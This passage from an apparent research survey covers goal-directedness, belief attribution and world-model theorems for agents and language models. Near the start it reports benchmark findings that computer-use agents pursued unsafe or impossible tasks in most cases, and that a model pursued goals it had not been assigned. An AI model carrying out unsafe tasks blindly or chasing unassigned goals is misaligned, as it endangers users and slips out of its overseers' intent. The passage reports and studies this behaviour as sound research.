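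The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, including one that tested whether they would rebuild a fallen tower, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. The models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking. The method's main weakness is the assumption that a model does its best on the separate parts, so a model that was equally careless everywhere would appear fully goal-directed. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model that training has made brief may be pursuing another goal when it stops measuring.

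The benchmark *Just Do It!?* (2025) uses the term differently. It tests agents that operate computers for "blind goal-directedness", meaning that they pursue a task even when it is unsafe or impossible. The models showed such intentions in 80.8% of cases on average. Small models often failed to carry them out, which again shows how much a system's aims and abilities can differ. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, showed them in 84.4% of cases but carried them out in only 21.1%.

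All these scores depend on behaviour, and a system may act on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the internal activity of the model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids towards a goal square. They trained a second network to reconstruct a map of the grid from this activity, then checked whether each move was optimal on that map.

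On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid, compared with about 87% on the real one. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to having reduced a blurred map to single positions for the agent and the goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures of purpose may be errors about the layout. Chance may explain part of this share, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, and the share ranged from 88% in the most open grids where errors occurred to 37% in mazes.

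The model also had goals it had not been assigned. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Scoring the model only on its assigned goal would count these detours simply as errors.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) look for the goal inside the model. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct programs to write in several steps, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, whose output indicates the next step before the model writes any code for it. A description based on this output matched the next step more than 90%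 of the time, three tokens (words or word fragments) ahead. When the researchers copied the output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same step in C++, with success rates of up to 96%.

This is stronger evidence than a good prediction, because the researchers changed the internal state and the behaviour changed to match, in different words suited to the new setting. But the model could still do most of its tasks when those 122 heads couldn't read the instructions, and its performance dropped sharply only when the researchers cut off 250 heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and works out again what remains to be done, so it doesn't seem to hold a goal in place while it works. By controlling what the heads read from the instructions partway through a step,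 they could make the model switch to a different step.

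## When an internal state counts as a belief

Dennett's observer ascribes beliefs to a system, and Demski's observer needs beliefs of her own to recognize an agent. Neither account specifies which physical states are beliefs. The simplest answer is that a state is a belief about anything it is correlated with. A mouse would then have a belief about the cheese if some state of its brain varied with the cheese's location.

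*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) relies on this idea. It estimates an agent's beliefs with probes, which are models trained to predict facts about the world from the agent's internal activity. The facts are the agent's position on a grid, whether it has a key, and the state of a door. A probe that accurately predicts the door's state shows that the activity carries information about the door, but not that the agent believes the door is open. The paper therefore also compares the probes' estimates with what the agent does.

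Correlation is too common to be enough for belief. The width of a tree ring carries information about rainfall, and a footprint carries information about a foot, but neither is a belief. Information of this kind also can't be false, as a belief can. Suppose the ordinary mouse has a brain state L, and when L occurs the cheese is on the left four times in five and on the right otherwise. When the cheese is on the right, we would like to say that the mouse is mistaken, but the correlation is only that L raises the probability of "left" to 0.8, which is still true on those occasions. Ramana and others, in *dialogue on what it means for something to have a function*, give the example of Santa Claus, whom people can think about although he has never had any effect on them.

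We could say instead that a state means whatever it matches best, which allows for a few errors. Demski's counterexample is a blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes she is in London. Her detailed picture of her surroundings is still about them, even though it may be entirely wrong.

### What a process has optimized the state to match

Demski favours teleosemantics, the view that a state means what some process has optimized it to correspond to. If learning has adjusted the mouse's brain so that L occurs when the cheese is on the left, then L means that the cheese is on the left, and it is false one time in five. On this view, a map is about a city and not the other way round because mapmakers change the map to fit the city, even though the mutual information between the two is symmetric.

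Teleosemantics also separates what a message means from what we can infer from it. If someone tells you your hair is a mess, you might conclude that they dislike you. But if they chose the words only to describe your hair accurately, the words mean only that your hair is a mess. A liar who claims to be rich chooses words for their effect, not their accuracy. In Demski's view, the liar's words get their meaning from the other speakers of the language, who correct mistakes and discourage lying.

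The definition looks circular when we combine it with Demski's account of agency. A state is a belief if some process has optimized it for accuracy, and a process optimizes something if an observer would copy its choices, but the observer needs beliefs to decide whether to copy them. The best way to break the circle is to start from a kind of optimization that involves no beliefs, such as natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents of such theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. This approach also excludes tree rings, because trees didn't evolve rings as a record of rainfall.

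However, whether a state is a belief then depends on its history. The usual objection is the case of Swampman, a human being who forms by chance from matter in a swamp. He would talk and act like anyone else, but on this view his thoughts would mean nothing, because no process has selected them for anything. Demski replies in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* that the thoughts do have meaning, because we can explain them well as optimized for accuracy, just as we can explain a grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. But only an observer with beliefs can judge an explanation to be good, so this reply makes the definition of belief circular again.

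Flint's definition of optimization suggests a test that might avoid both problems but is too easy to pass. We could disturb a state and see whether it comes to match the world again. Swampman would pass whatever his history, because if someone lies to him about the time, he will correct his belief when he sees a clock. But a stone warmed in someone's hands would also pass, because it returns to the temperature of the air, and it has no beliefs about temperature. Selection seems the better basis, since its main drawback is a strange verdict about Swampman, who will almost certainly never exist.

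### States that change as Bayes' rule requires

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, disregard a system's history and ask whether its states change as beliefs should. An observer chooses an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each internal state y a probability distribution over something hidden, such as where the cheese is. She also chooses a model φ, which gives the probability of each input s for each hidden possibility h. If the hidden thing stays the same over time, the interpretation is consistent when, for every input s that can take the system from state y to state y′,

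ψ(h|y′) = φ(s|h) ψ(h|y) / Σ φ(s|k) ψ(k|y), summed over every possibility k

This is Bayes' rule. It doesn't restrict what the system believes after an input that the model rules out. The condition also doesn't depend on the actual world, so consistent beliefs can be false. For example, a mouse with a useless sense of smell could assume that its nose was reliable and still update its beliefs consistently with that assumption.

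Consistent updating is a weak requirement. One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a machine that only counts how often it receives each of two inputs. We can interpret it as working out the bias of a coin, though few people would say a pair of counters has beliefs.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals and actions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It consists of hidden states, actions, sensor readings, a reward for each action in each hidden state, and the probabilities of the next hidden state and reading after each action. We can interpret a system as solving a POMDP if its beliefs are consistent and it always takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo call the system and the POMDP together an agent.

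For example, suppose the cheese stays on one side throughout a trial, and the mouse can sniff as often as it likes before it chooses a side. Each sniff points to the correct side 80% of the time. Each sniff lowers the mouse's score by 0.05, and eating the cheese raises it by 1. The mouse's brain works like a dial that starts at 0. It moves up by one when a sniff points left and down by one when a sniff points right. At 2 the mouse goes left, at −2 it goes right, and otherwise it sniffs again.

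We can interpret position n on the dial as a probability of 4ⁿ/(1 + 4ⁿ) that the cheese is on the left, because each sniff that points left multiplies the odds by four. The table gives the expected reward for each option, minus the penalty for sniffing. The negative positions are mirror images of the positive ones.

| Position | Probability that the cheese is on the left | Expected reward for sniffing again | Expected reward for choosing a side now | What the mouse does |
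|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.5 | Sniffs |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.8 | Sniffs |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Goes left |

The mouse always takes the better option, so it solves this POMDP. Biehl and Virgo's own example is a machine whose state is a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine changes its action when the number reaches 0.1188, the probability at which the best action changes.

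The same dial has other interpretations. If sniffs are right only 70% of the time, the probabilities at positions 1 and 2 are 0.7 and 0.84, and stopping at 2 is still best. The mouse would also behave in exactly the same way if it wanted to avoid the cheese and believed that its nose usually points to the wrong side. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) accepts that the observer, not the system, chooses the interpretation map.

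The condition is also too strict in one respect. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states could move from any state to any other after every input, a consistent interpretation would have to assign the same belief to all of its states. This holds however improbable most of those moves are. A little random noise in the mouse's dial could therefore mean that its beliefs never change. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition excludes approximate reasoning, but a definition that covers real animals would have to allow for it.

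### Beliefs and goals inferred from behaviour alone

An observer often can't see a system's internal states, so in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) interpret only its behaviour. They describe a system as a transducer, which produces an output with some probability, receives an input, and then becomes another transducer for the next step. A transducer therefore specifies how the system would behave after any possible history of inputs and outputs. The proofs are in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*.

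A teleo-environment is a transducer that takes the system's actions as inputs and returns sensor readings, together with a success signal that the system may not be able to see. It represents the system's beliefs about its surroundings and its goal, which is to succeed at least once. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other policy would have a higher probability of success in it than the system's own.

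Every system has some interpretation of this kind, because all policies are optimal if success doesn't depend on what the system does. A teleo-environment for which only the system's own policy is optimal would be more informative. McGregor and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when the policy is deterministic. A policy that uses chance is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each of those policies. For any deterministic policy, we can construct a teleo-environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. For example, the mouse that always goes left is perfectly rational if it believes that it will starve unless it does so.

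This makes it hard to recognize agents by their behaviour. Orseau and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only a few possible goals, such as reaching one of four balloons. McGregor and colleagues have no rule for preferring natural interpretations to contrived ones, which they consider a crucial gap. They also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in the same situations, such as the belief that a jar contains seven biscuits and that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

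McGregor and colleagues' other main result describes how the attributed beliefs change. If a policy is optimal now, then after any possible series of actions and readings, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but is calculated as if the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering.

Suppose a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the system enters room X, and if it fails, the system enters room Y. The two rooms look the same. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. A system that used Bayes' rule and considered only the next step would be 90% sure it was in X and would choose A, which leaves the overall chance of success at 0.9. Choosing B raises that chance to 1, because a system in X has already succeeded. An optimal system therefore acts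 as if it were certain of being in Y. An observer can return to the ordinary form of Bayes' rule by redescribing the goal so that success can happen only once. The belief we attribute to the system thus depends partly on how we describe its goal.

Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so McGregor and colleagues also consider policies that are the best within a restricted class. The result about updating still holds if the class is closed under splicing, meaning that it contains every policy that follows one member until a particular history occurs and then switches to another. Policies without memory don't form such a class, because a system has to remember what has happened to know when to switch.

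The standard example is an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, she has to take the second of two identical exits, but she can't remember whether she has already passed one. She fails if she always turns off or never does. Her best policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. After passing the first exit, a driver with correctly updated beliefs would always take the next one, but she still takes it only half the time. We therefore can't attribute beliefs to her that follow exact Bayesian updating, even though she does as well as anyone with her memory could, so this requirement is too strict for systems with limited memory.

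### One model for belief and desire

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses one probability model for both beliefs and desires. McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, explain the quantity that the system minimizes, called free energy:

F = D(q(h|b) ‖ p(h|s)) − ln p(s)

Here b is the state of the brain, q is the belief that b encodes about the hidden state h, s is what the system senses, and p is the system's model of the world. The first term is the divergence of the belief from the one that Bayes' rule would give. The second term is larger when the sensation is less probable under the model.

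Perception lowers F by changing the belief b to fit the world. Suppose the mouse considers both sides equally likely, then takes a sniff that points left and is 80% reliable. If it keeps its old belief, F is 0.92 nats. Raising the probability of "left" to 0.8 makes the first term zero and lowers F to 0.69 nats.

Action lowers F by changing s, which fits the world to the model. Suppose the mouse's model gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling full and 0.1 to feeling hungry. The second term is 2.3 nats when the mouse feels hungry and 0.1 nats when it feels full, so the mouse can lower F by eating, and the probability of 0.9 acts as a desire to feel full.

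McGregor and colleagues call such states "expectances", which cover both predictions and intentions. One argument for merging the two is that an animal has only one brain state, so having a single quantity drive both perception and action is arguably more biologically realistic. The merger also explains compromises. Someone who tries to move an arm and meets resistance may push harder, learn that the arm can't move that far, and settle for a smaller movement, all of which reduce the mismatch between expectance and reality.

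The argument against merging predictions and intentions is that they call for opposite responses to failure. If you predict that your arm will move and it doesn't, you should revise the prediction, but if you intend it to move, you should try harder. The hungry mouse could also lower F by coming to expect hunger. To explain why it eats instead, we have to suppose that its expectation of being full resists the evidence. People ordinarily distinguish desires from beliefs by this resistance. Teleosemantics also supports the distinction, because no process optimizes the expectation of being full for accuracy.

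McGregor and colleagues point out that a program can keep beliefs and desires separate by minimizing F twice, once with a belief about where it is and once with a desired distribution over where it will be, which takes little extra computation. They build a simple agent that lives on a ring of cells, senses only whether a chemical's concentration is high or low, and tries to reach a particular cell.

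Active inference also has a version for physical systems in general. If a system interacts with its surroundings only through its sensors and actions, and meets some further conditions, we can interpret its internal states as a best estimate of the world and a degree of uncertainty about it. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) notes that this interpretation is not unique. Biehl and Virgo object that the original work on this version derives the system's model from its actual surroundings, so the model can't differ from them. This is a problem because an account of belief has to allow for a system that is wrong about how the world works.

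### Active inference and expected utility

An active inference agent chooses between actions using expected free energy. In a world that the agent can observe completely, this is the divergence D(p_a‖q), where p_a is the distribution of outcomes that action a produces and q is the distribution the agent prefers (Kuhn 2025, *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*). Wentworth showed that an expected utility maximizer minimizes this divergence plus the entropy of the outcomes. An active inference agent minimizes only the divergence, which can change its choice. For example, if q gives eating a probability of 0.8, the agent would choose to miss a fifth of its meals.

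If parts of the world are hidden, expected free energy also gives credit for information:

G = −(expected information about the hidden state) − E[ln q(o)]

where q(o) is the preferred probability of observation o, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest G. Some proponents conclude that expected utility theory is a special case of active inference, and that only active inference explains curiosity.

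Kuhn disputes this with the example of a T-shaped maze. One arm contains a reward and the other a punishment, and a cue in the stem reveals which is which. Once the agent enters an arm, it can't leave. If the payoffs are 1 and −1, guessing yields 0 on average, while looking at the cue first yields 1. An expected utility maximizer that plans two steps ahead therefore looks at the cue too. Kuhn shows that the two theories agree in fully observable worlds if we limit how much information the utility maximizer can process, and that they differ slightly when parts of the world are hidden.

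### Criteria for agency and a T-maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use the theory to define agency in AI systems. They require actions to be intentional (based on the system's beliefs and desires), rational (following from its model of the world) and explainable (an observer can trace each action to its causes inside the system). Unlike the merged version of active inference, theirs separates beliefs, which are probabilities of hidden states, from desires, which are preferred probabilities of observations.

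Wilson and colleagues test the idea in a T-maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue, and it plans only one step ahead. It still looks at the cue first, because the cue supplies 1 bit of information. They then use the agent's own beliefs about what each action would do to calculate its empowerment, which is the most information that its choice of action could carry to its next observation.

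| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | Left and right both lead to cheese or shock with equal chance, so they count as one option |
| After entering an arm | 0 | Every action gives the same observation |
| After seeing the cue | 1.58 | All three actions give different observations |

The result shows how knowledge can increase control, since the cue changes only what the agent knows. But empowerment has problems as a measure of agency, which Wilson and colleagues partly acknowledge. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so every action leads to different observations and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. They also note that if empowerment took into account what a cheese-loving agent would choose, it would always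 be zero, because the agent's preferences leave it only one option at each step.

Wilson and colleagues treat the three empowerment values as low, intermediate and high agency. They argue that each level calls for a different kind of governance, from physical barriers at the lowest level to influence over an agent's preferences at the highest. But an agent that looks at the cue and then collects the cheese passes through all three levels in a single trial, while its goal stays the same. Its empowerment therefore describes its current situation better than the kind of agent it is.

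## Whether success requires a model of the world

Yudkowsky's and Flint's definitions of optimization don't require a system to have any particular internal structure, while theories such as active inference assume that an agent has a model of its world. The two approaches would pick out many of the same systems if success were impossible without a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that success is possible without one, because the world is its own best model and a system can keep reacting to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to refute him with a proof in *General agents contain world models*.

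Several theorems about success and world models use the word "model" in different ways. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is the weakest of these, since it shows only that some actions must carry information about the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" in AI research can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator.

### The good regulator theorem

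Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, concluded that the brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently. In their setup, the world is in a state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is optimal if the entropy of Z is as low as possible.

For the proof, suppose that a regulator's actions in some state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. The regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it isn't optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and we can replace them with a single action. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator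 a model.

This result is much weaker than the title, because the function can be constant. A mouse that always sits still is certain to go hungry, and because its outcome is certain, it counts as a model of the cheese even though it ignores the cheese. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and set these aside as unnecessarily complex. The proof also lets the action depend directly on the state, so the regulator never has to work out what the state is.

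Low entropy can also mean a bad outcome, as it did for the contrary mouse. A commenter on a later post about the theorem imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. By the theorem's standard, a regulator that does nothing there is better than one that cleans up only some of the time. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this theorem and a related one from control theory provide no evidence that agents need internal models, because the theorems' definition of a model also fits systems that don't use one.

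### Remembering enough for any game

John Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) by giving the regulator something to remember. It receives some data X about the world, stores a summary M, and then receives further data Y before it acts. Y determines which "game" the regulator is playing, meaning which actions pay off in which states. Wentworth makes three assumptions:

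- The regulator maximizes expected utility.
- M contains no more information than this requires.
- The games are varied enough that, for any two different beliefs about the world that X could justify, the best action differs in at least one game.

Under these assumptions, M must be equivalent to the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the states of the world, given X. If two sets of data lead to different probabilities, some game requires different actions for them, so M has to distinguish them. If they lead to the same probabilities, the best actions are the same in every game, and distinguishing them would waste memory.

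For example, suppose a mouse sniffs the air in the evening and chooses a side in the morning. After sniffing, the probability that the cheese is on the left might be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. If the mouse only ever has to choose a side, it needs to remember only which side is more likely. But suppose it might also find a crumb in the morning, worth 0.7 of a cheese, and must choose between taking the crumb and trying for the cheese. It should take the crumb if its confidence in the more likely side is 0.6 and try for the cheese if it is 0.8, so it also has to remember how confident it was. If the crumb could be any size, the mouse would need to remember the exact probability.

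"Model" here means a belief about the present state of the world, stored in a definite place, which is a large improvement on a function that might be constant. Dropping the assumption of minimal memory changes little, because M still determines the probabilities, though it can contain other things too. Perfect play is a more demanding requirement. Readers of the post applied the result to neural networks, with the training data as X, the network's parameters as M and each new input as Y. But real networks don't play perfectly, and Wentworth cautioned that each application would need careful setting up.

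### A model that an observer can always supply

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, by Virgo and colleagues, keeps the generality of the 1970 theorem and changes what "model" means. An observer chooses a set of good states, each of which pairs a state of the agent with a state of its environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good states include a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once in it. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x.

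Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. That is, after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that the old belief, the action and the reading leave possible. It may also include other states, since the agent is allowed to forget. The proof assumes that everything is deterministic.

For example, suppose a thermostat controls heating that warms a room by one degree per step, and the room cools by one degree per step when the heating is off. After each step, the thermostat switches to "on" if the temperature is below 20 degrees and to "off" otherwise. The good temperatures are 18 to 21 degrees. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heating on, it alternates between 19 with the heating on and 20 with it off. The observer can take these two combinations as R, and "on" then means that the room is at exactly 19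 degrees. But the temperature also stays within the good range from some other starting combinations. If R includes all of them, "on" means only that the room is somewhere from 18 to 20 degrees. The precision of the thermostat's beliefs therefore depends on the observer's choice of R.

The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, so an animal that keeps its own temperature steady has a model of its surroundings in this sense. A doorstop also has a model, but it has only one state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They have no measure of triviality yet, and without one we can't use the theorem to tell which systems need a model. The observer also has to know the environment to construct R, so the model may contain knowledge that only the observer has.

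### One task in many environments

The next theorem is about how a system acts when its environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision after observing part of its environment. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable, either with certainty or with some probability. The agent knows what the change was but can't practise before it decides.

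According to the theorem, if the agent makes the best decision after every such change, we can work out the causal structure of its environment from its decisions. This includes every variable that influences the agent's utility, even those it never observes, as well as which variables cause which and with what probabilities. "Model" here means this causal network, which predicts the effects of interventions as well as correlations.

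To see how decisions can reveal causes, imagine two laboratories, each with a mouse between two lamps. In the first, an experimenter hides cheese on one side and then lights a lamp, choosing the side with the cheese 80% of the time. In the second, one of the lamps comes on at random, and the experimenter then hides the cheese beside it 80% of the time. Records of lamps and cheese from the two laboratories look the same.

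Suppose someone switches on the left lamp by hand. In the first laboratory, the cheese is still equally likely to be on either side. In the second, it is on the left with probability 0.8. Now suppose the experimenter also puts the cheese on the right with probability q. In the second laboratory, the chance that it is on the left becomes 0.8(1 − q), so left is the best choice until q reaches 0.375. In the first, right is the best choice as soon as q is above zero. If a mouse chooses well in every case, the value of q at which it switches sides therefore shows what causes what and how strongly. Richens and Everitt generalize this method by varying the probabilities of the changes and finding the points at which the best decision switches.

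If the agent's decisions are only nearly the best, the recovered model is approximate. For small shortfalls, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments in the mathematical sense, and the exceptions require an exact coincidence of probabilities. For example, a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average never changes the best decision, so nothing about it can be inferred from the agent's decisions.

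The two main assumptions are restrictive. The agent must handle changes to every relevant variable, which few real systems could do. Its decision also must not affect its utility by changing the environment. The mouse's choice of a side satisfies this, but a walk along a corridor doesn't, because each step changes where the mouse is. Richens and Everitt expected that the second assumption could be dropped, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that, according to its title, obtains the result "even under mediation".

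The theorem rules out practice, so it doesn't cover every agent under the causal definition, which Everitt co-wrote. The mouse can adapt to crossed passages by trial and error, so the theorem doesn't show that it had a causal model beforehand.

### Many tasks in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues then kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the left square and then returning to the middle, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

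The theorem states that the agent's choices are enough to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The icy mouse from the causal definition illustrates the extraction. When the mouse chooses right, it ends up on the right with probability 0.75, and this probability is what we are trying to find. After each try, the mouse goes back to the middle.

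1. We give the mouse a goal that it can reach in either of two ways. Over its next 100 attempts to go right, either at most r must succeed, or more than r must. Each way has to begin with a different move, so the mouse's first move shows which one it has chosen.
2. We repeat the question with higher and higher values of r. When r is low, "more than r" is the better choice, and when r is high, "at most r" is.
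3. The best choice switches when r reaches the median number of successes, which is 75.
4. Dividing by 100 gives 0.75.

The error arises because an imperfect mouse may switch a little too early or too late. For P = 0.75, the bound on the error is about 0.06 if the agent is perfect at goals with up to 100 subgoals. It is about 0.02 if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 10,000 subgoals. Even an agent that usually fails therefore needs an accurate model to reach this success rate on long goals. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large compared with a small P.

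Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

"Model" here means a set of probabilities that anyone could use to simulate the environment. Unlike Virgo and colleagues' observer, the person extracting these probabilities doesn't need to know them already. But the probabilities don't always show what causes what, because when two features of the environment change together in the same step, either could be the cause. Agents that cope with new environments therefore have to know more than agents that only take on new goals.

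The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two ways would achieve at least half the best success rate and reveal nothing.

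Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. We can ask the icy mouse to choose between several successes in a row and several failures in a row. A perfect mouse would rather try for four successes than one failure, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32 and the chance of a failure is 0.25. It would rather try for one failure than five successes, since 0.75⁵ is about 0.24. These two choices show that the mouse's chance of success on each try lies between about 0.724 and 0.755.

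The result for hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the agent can reach the test goals by moving at random for as long as necessary. It only needs to know which of the two ways is more likely to work. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent may succeed without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looks the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

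### A lookup table and a system with one task

Suppose a machine chooses its actions only by looking them up in a table, where someone has written the best action for every possible goal and history. The methods of Richens and his colleagues use only an agent's choices, so they would extract the same model from this table as from a system that plans. Richens and his colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model for planning. The table contains information about the world because whoever filled it in had to have that information, much as the mouse with a fixed reflex owes its success to natural selection.

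A table like this would be far too large to be practical. If a system receives one of two possible observations at each step, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 observations, and the table needs a row for each combination of sequence and goal. But an impractical table is still logically possible, so a theorem about what success logically requires can exclude it only with a further assumption, such as a limit on size.

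A system with one task in one environment is at the other extreme. The icy mouse does best to choose right whenever the chance of ending up on the chosen side and the chance that the cheese is on the right are both above a half, or both below. Its choice shows only whether this condition holds. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even though its choices put no limits on what the probabilities could be. The table compares how the theorems treat the two cases.

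| Theorem | What "model" means | Does a perfect lookup table have one? | Must a system with one task have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator | An action that is a function of the state | Yes | Yes, but the function may be constant |
| Wentworth's repair | A stored belief about the state | Yes, in what it keeps between the two rounds of data | No |
| Embodied agents | Beliefs that an observer can ascribe | Yes | Yes, but they may never change |
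| Many environments | A causal network that we can recover from decisions | Yes | Yes, if it succeeds after enough changes |
| Many goals | Transition probabilities that we can recover from choices | Yes | No |

Brooks was therefore right about systems with narrow tasks in stable surroundings. The theorems show that a system that can pursue many long goals, or one goal through many changes, must contain the information somewhere, but they don't show that the information takes the form of a separate representation.

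### The agent structure problem

Most people who say an agent has a model of the world mean more than this. They picture separate parts for beliefs and goals, and a process that uses both to choose actions. The agent structure problem is whether behaving like an agent implies having such parts. According to the wiki page *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant raised it in a short post in 2019, and it became better known when Wentworth offered a bounty for progress.

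Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes an agent as having a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results. He imagines running every possible policy in a wide range of environments and keeping only those that do well. The range has to be wide because simple tricks can solve narrow problems. For example, a system without a map can always get out of a maze that has no loops by following the left-hand wall.

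Altair suggests two ways to exclude lookup tables. One is to limit the length of a policy's description, which forces any successful policy to compress the table. The other is to keep adding environments until the table has no row for what happens. He hopes for a theorem that gives the least amount of agent structure a policy must have, given its length, how long it has run and how far it falls short of ideal performance. Nobody can yet state this as a conjecture, because "amount of agent structure" has no definition. Altair would be just as interested in a disproof, which would be a policy that does well everywhere without any such structure.

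The existing theorems fall short of this mainly because they take the goals as given. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, established methods infer a goal from a policy and a model, and their own method infers a model from a policy and a goal. Each of these starts with two of the three, but the agent structure problem starts with only the policy, which can fit several combinations of model and goal, as the sniffing mouse's did.

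In 2026 Cifuentes, Altair's colleague at Dovetail, proved a theorem that made progress on the world model, but the agent in it still receives its goals from outside, and the proof doesn't require the agent to plan. A lookup table can make all the same choices as an agent that plans, so a theorem about planning would have to refer to something other than choices, such as the length of the program or the order of its computations.

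## Whether optimization is in the system or in the description

A slime mould, a single-celled organism, can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes how four fields might see it. A control theorist sees it as a network of feedback loops and a minimal kind of agent, and a developmental biologist sees it as a clear case of goal-directed behaviour. A computer scientist might see optimization without real agency. A cognitive scientist would probably see no agent, because the organism has no working memory and doesn't represent its goal.

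This disagreement is partly about facts. The cognitive scientist's account predicts that solving one maze won't help the slime mould with a different one, which an experiment could test. The disagreement is also partly about words, since researchers in different fields define "agent" differently. But observers who share a definition can still reach different conclusions, because most definitions require the observer to choose a baseline, a goal or a boundary around the system.

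### The world without the optimizer

Demski objects that Yudkowsky's baseline requires us to find the optimizer before we can imagine the world without it. He therefore regards the measure as a check on agents we have already found, not as a way to find them. He accepts that people manage well enough in everyday cases, such as judging a friend's competence by imagining an average person in the friend's place, but he doubts that there is a general mathematical rule for doing this.

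Even when we know what to remove, we have to decide what to put in its place. An ordinary mouse that reaches the cheese scores 1 bit if the baseline is a random mouse and 0 bits if the baseline is a mouse that never misses. If the baseline is an empty cage, where the cheese is never eaten, the score is infinite.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that someone who knew everything would never be surprised by an outcome, and so would find no optimizers. Altair replied that the baseline is a hypothesis to test, and the observer doesn't have to believe it. We can be certain that a robot will tidy a room and still ask how likely a tidy room would be without the robot. In an example from the same discussion, that probability is 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits however well we understand it.

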